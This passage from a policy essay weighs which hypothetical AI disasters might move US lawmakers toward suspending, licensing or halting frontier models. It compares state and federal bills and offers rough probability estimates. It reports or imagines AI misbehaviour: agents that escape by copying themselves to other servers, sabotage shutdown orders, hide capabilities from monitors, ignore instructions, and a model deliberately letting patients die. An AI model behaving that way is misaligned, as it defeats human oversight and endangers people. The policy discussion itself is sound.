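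| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously hurt | More than $1 billion | Risks that developers must plan for and report on | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 killed or seriously hurt | More than $1 billion | The same | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 killed | $100 million | Events that let officials order a shutdown | In a House committee |

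The legal blog Inside Global Tech gives the figures for SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and legislators halved it before the bill passed. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't treat a fall in share prices as damage, so a stock-market crash after an accident would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

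These numbers define legal duties and don't predict how politicians would react to a disaster. But California and New York settled on 50 to 100 people, which is close to the death tolls that led to drug licensing.

The state laws also passed before anyone had tied 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage to a frontier model in a single incident. California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that December. California had a failed bill to learn from instead. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* mentions that bill's veto and a report Governor Newsom commissioned, which recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protection.

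But New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest rules. The first version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and that the amended law of March 2026 contains neither rule. The amended law also cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. States could therefore pass disclosure rules without a disaster, but New York could not keep a limited power to stop a release.

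The amended law includes a requirement that slightly resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it registers the company but involves no assessment of whether its models are safe.

Of the five, only the Kill Switch Act connects a number of deaths to an order that stops a model. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) that the June letter to Anthropic rested on no defined thresholds and left officials nothing between inaction and a shutdown. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the homeland security secretary slow or shut down a model after any of these events:

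- the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it hides a capability or action from a monitoring system
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last three require no harm. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, much as an airline must obey an FAA emergency order.

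But the bill has some large gaps. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began during a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, because the bill defines one common type of test as happening in a controlled environment. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court took "such technology" to mean one particular model, every new model would be exempt at first. The secretary could change this definition by rule.

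### Four events in early 2027

Suppose each of these events happens in January 2027, when Democrats control Congress, Trump is president, and the bills of December 2026 are still pending. A suspension means a binding federal order against at least one model. Licensing means a law requiring prior approval has passed, even if it hasn't taken effect. A halt means new releases or training stop at all the leading companies for at least a month, not counting voluntary pauses. Nationalization means the government takes majority ownership or operating control of at least one of those companies.

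**An escaped agent does $10 billion of damage and kills nobody.** It copies itself to rented servers and corrupts payment records for nine days. The closest precedent in cost is NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017 that did about $10 billion of damage. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges but didn't introduce licensing for software. An escaped agent would be more frightening because nobody would have ordered the attack. Officials might still see little point in a suspension, since the developer would already have switched off its own copies and an order could not stop the others.

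**One product clearly causes ten deaths.** A health assistant tells patients to combine two medicines, and the logs show it. The company would probably withdraw the product within hours, before anyone ordered it to. If the assistant counted as a medical device, the FDA could order a recall. Congress would hold hearings, and several states would pass laws on medical chatbots. Few people would conclude that all frontier models should require a licence.

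**An infrastructure failure kills 200 people, and investigators trace it to one laboratory's model.** An agent that manages a regional power grid ignores an instruction during a cold spell and cuts off the wrong cities. Texas had a grid failure of this size in February 2021, when the state counted 246 deaths from a winter storm and the blackouts. Within four months, its legislature required power plants to prepare for cold weather. Likewise, the easiest response to the AI accident would be a rule keeping AI agents off power grids. But the fact that the agent ignored an instruction would also be a strong argument for the bills already in Congress.

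**An epidemic kills 5,000 people, and experts dispute whether AI helped.** As in the example of the two port cities, police have a suspect but no record of conversations with an AI. Congress would probably focus mostly on vaccines and laboratories.

| Event | Suspension | Licensing | Halt | Nationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent, $10 billion, no deaths | 50% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| Ten deaths, one product | 35% | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
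| 200 deaths, one laboratory's model | 70% | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| 5,000 deaths, disputed AI help | 25% | 5% | 2% | Under 1% |

Any of these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the smallest ones by more. Their order is more reliable. The escaped agent ranks above the ten deaths because an escape would suggest that the next model might do worse.

The licensing figures come from multiplying three guesses. For the 200 deaths, Congress might have a 60% chance of passing a strong law on frontier models within a year. Such a law might have a 40% chance of requiring prior approval, because two of the three leading bills would only let the government block a model. The president might be equally likely to sign or veto it, and Congress might override a veto one time in five, which gives the law a 60% chance of surviving (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The result is

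0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 ≈ 0.14

or 14%. For the escaped agent, the first two guesses are 50% and 35%. They are 20% and 20% for the ten deaths, and 35% and 25% for the epidemic.

If the epidemic suspect's conversations with the AI model survived, and testers found that several other models would have given him the same help, the chance of licensing might rise from 5% to about 40%, and the chance of a halt from 2% to perhaps 25%.

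### What a ready bill or a hostile president would change

The same three guesses can show how the chance of licensing after the 200 deaths depends on Congress and the president:

| Licensing bill when the event happens | President would sign | President undecided | President would veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has drafted one | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| Introduced, as in December 2026 | 24% | 14% | 5% |
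| Already through one chamber | 60% | 36% | 12% |

A bill that had already passed one chamber would be more likely to pass the other, and the resulting law would be more likely to require prior approval. Together, these changes would make an unlikely law probable if the president agreed. Getting a bill through the House could therefore help advocates of licensing more than any plausible difference in the size of the accident.

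Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump said before the midterms he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. To override a veto, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A contested bill already needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster, so an override would take only seven more. The House would be harder, because an override there would take 72 more votes than the 218 needed to pass a bill.

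If Democrats had 230 representatives and 52 senators, and all of them voted to override a veto, they would still need 60 House Republicans and 15 Republican senators. Democrats probably would not all agree, either. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over AI even within their own parties.

Such majorities are possible for a law that costs companies little, like the Take It Down Act, but licensing would cost AI companies far more. The annual defence bill might be a more realistic route, because members of both parties are reluctant to lose it. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of a defence bill.

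Even a mild proposal can fail soon after an alarming event. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut down their systems. Giella also quotes Bill Gates, who thinks politicians' talk of kill switches shows how little they understand the technology, since AI can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He would rather require companies to monitor their models.

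A suspension depends less on Congress. If the Kill Switch Act were already law, the chance of a suspension after the ten deaths, which would exactly meet the act's threshold, might be 60% instead of 35%. After the 200 deaths, it might be 85% instead of 70%. The act would make less difference after the epidemic, perhaps raising the chance from 25% to 35%, because the secretary would have to determine that the model caused the deaths. Lieu wants the bill passed before the old Congress ends, and in January he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, so the bill should at least get more attention.

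The act would only say that the secretary *may* order a shutdown, though. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, notes that the decision would belong to the Trump administration. A president who wanted to protect an AI company could do nothing, and Congress could not override that. But a president who opposes regulation may still like having the power to switch off a particular company's models, as the June letter to Anthropic suggests.

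### Is a disaster necessary?

Some people who worry about AI think waiting for a disaster is a mistake, because public concern has grown quickly without one. In their view, most politicians haven't understood the danger yet and will act once they do, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

The evidence supports this view for disclosure laws and suspensions, which governments have already imposed without a death. The nuclear comparison gives less reason to expect a halt. When governments understood what an atomic bomb could do, they raced to build one. Officials who became convinced that AI was extremely powerful might race to build it too.

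Other people doubt that even a terrible disaster would be persuasive. They cite a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven worried about it. The typical sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or something about as final) at 0.1%. That estimate would rise only to 0.25% if a series of worsening AI accidents ended in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage.

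That is weaker evidence about policy than it seems. An accident could meet the condition through damage alone, as the escaped agent would. The sceptics were also estimating the chance of extinction, and someone can think extinction very unlikely but still want to shut down a company whose product killed 100,000 people. The sceptics may have expected governments to react so strongly that extinction would become less likely.

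The same sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1% if independent testers found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. So a test result with no victims would change their minds more than 100,000 deaths would. Eleven people is a tiny sample, but the June letter and the reaction to Mythos also followed demonstrations of what a model could do.

### Would people understand it, and would it come in time?

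A disaster may also fail to persuade people who don't already have some idea of what it means. Some campaigners for a pause imagine an AI system that deliberately lets thousands of intensive-care patients die. In their scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, most of the public has settled on an explanation and stopped paying attention. The campaigners conclude that they have to explain the danger beforehand, just as they would if no disaster were coming.

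This is convincing for accidents with a hidden cause. It matters less when the cause is obvious, since people could object to Grok's pictures without a theory of AI. Preparation can also lead people to blame AI too quickly. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the FAA and CNN, and Giella writes that they increased concern about AI. The director of national intelligence said investigators had found no cyberattack, and nobody has shown that AI caused the outages. After several false warnings about AI, the public may ignore a correct one.

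The most serious worry is that an event big enough to cause a halt would come too late for the halt to help. One AI researcher, asked what would change their mind about the danger, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. A model that could do that might also be able to copy itself elsewhere, leaving officials with nobody they could order to shut it down.

Legislation is slow even when no model has escaped. If Congress passed a licensing law six months after an accident and gave the regulator 18 months to prepare, as the SAFE AI Act would for most of its rules, licensing would begin two years after the accident. Companies release new models every few months, so the law would first apply to models several generations more capable than the one that caused the accident.

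State legislators have drawn a similar conclusion. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called the summer's reports of rogue agents "a warning shot to us all". The sponsors had just passed AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, so they asked the companies to move first by agreeing among themselves on a slower pace that outsiders could verify. A company that slowed down would need to trust its rivals to do the same, and no such agreement was publicly known by early December.

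The worry about timing is a good reason to prefer powers that exist before the accident. But a smaller accident, such as one that kills ten people in 2027, might still help pass the law that officials need in 2029.

### Pricing a disaster before it happens

Governments could also estimate the damage from an AI disaster in advance. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing this by copying a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Daniel Carpenter is the historian of drug regulation whose work on the 1938 act appears above.

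After September 11, most people thought nobody could insure against terrorism, because there were too few attacks to learn from. Congress created a programme in 2002 to share the largest losses with insurers. The Treasury now writes a detailed attack scenario each year, and all but the smallest insurers in the market must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. Estimated losses from a modelled attack on nuclear plants were more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

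Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI. They admit that an AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. But they argue that the damage would often be of a kind insurers already study, such as a cloud failure or an epidemic. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives reason for caution. It says that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large they are, and that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature.

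The exercise would be useful even if the prices were inaccurate. Under the Kill Switch Act, an official might have to decide within a day whether an accident had done $100 million of damage, and a damage model prepared for a similar accident would make that decision much easier. The scenarios would also show officials which powers they lacked while there was still time to create them.

Insurers can't estimate how Congress would vote, though. To find that out, someone would have to ask legislators which of the same scenarios would persuade them to support licensing or a halt. They might not keep to their answers, but a senator who had publicly named 200 deaths as enough would find it harder to ask for more evidence after an incident that large.
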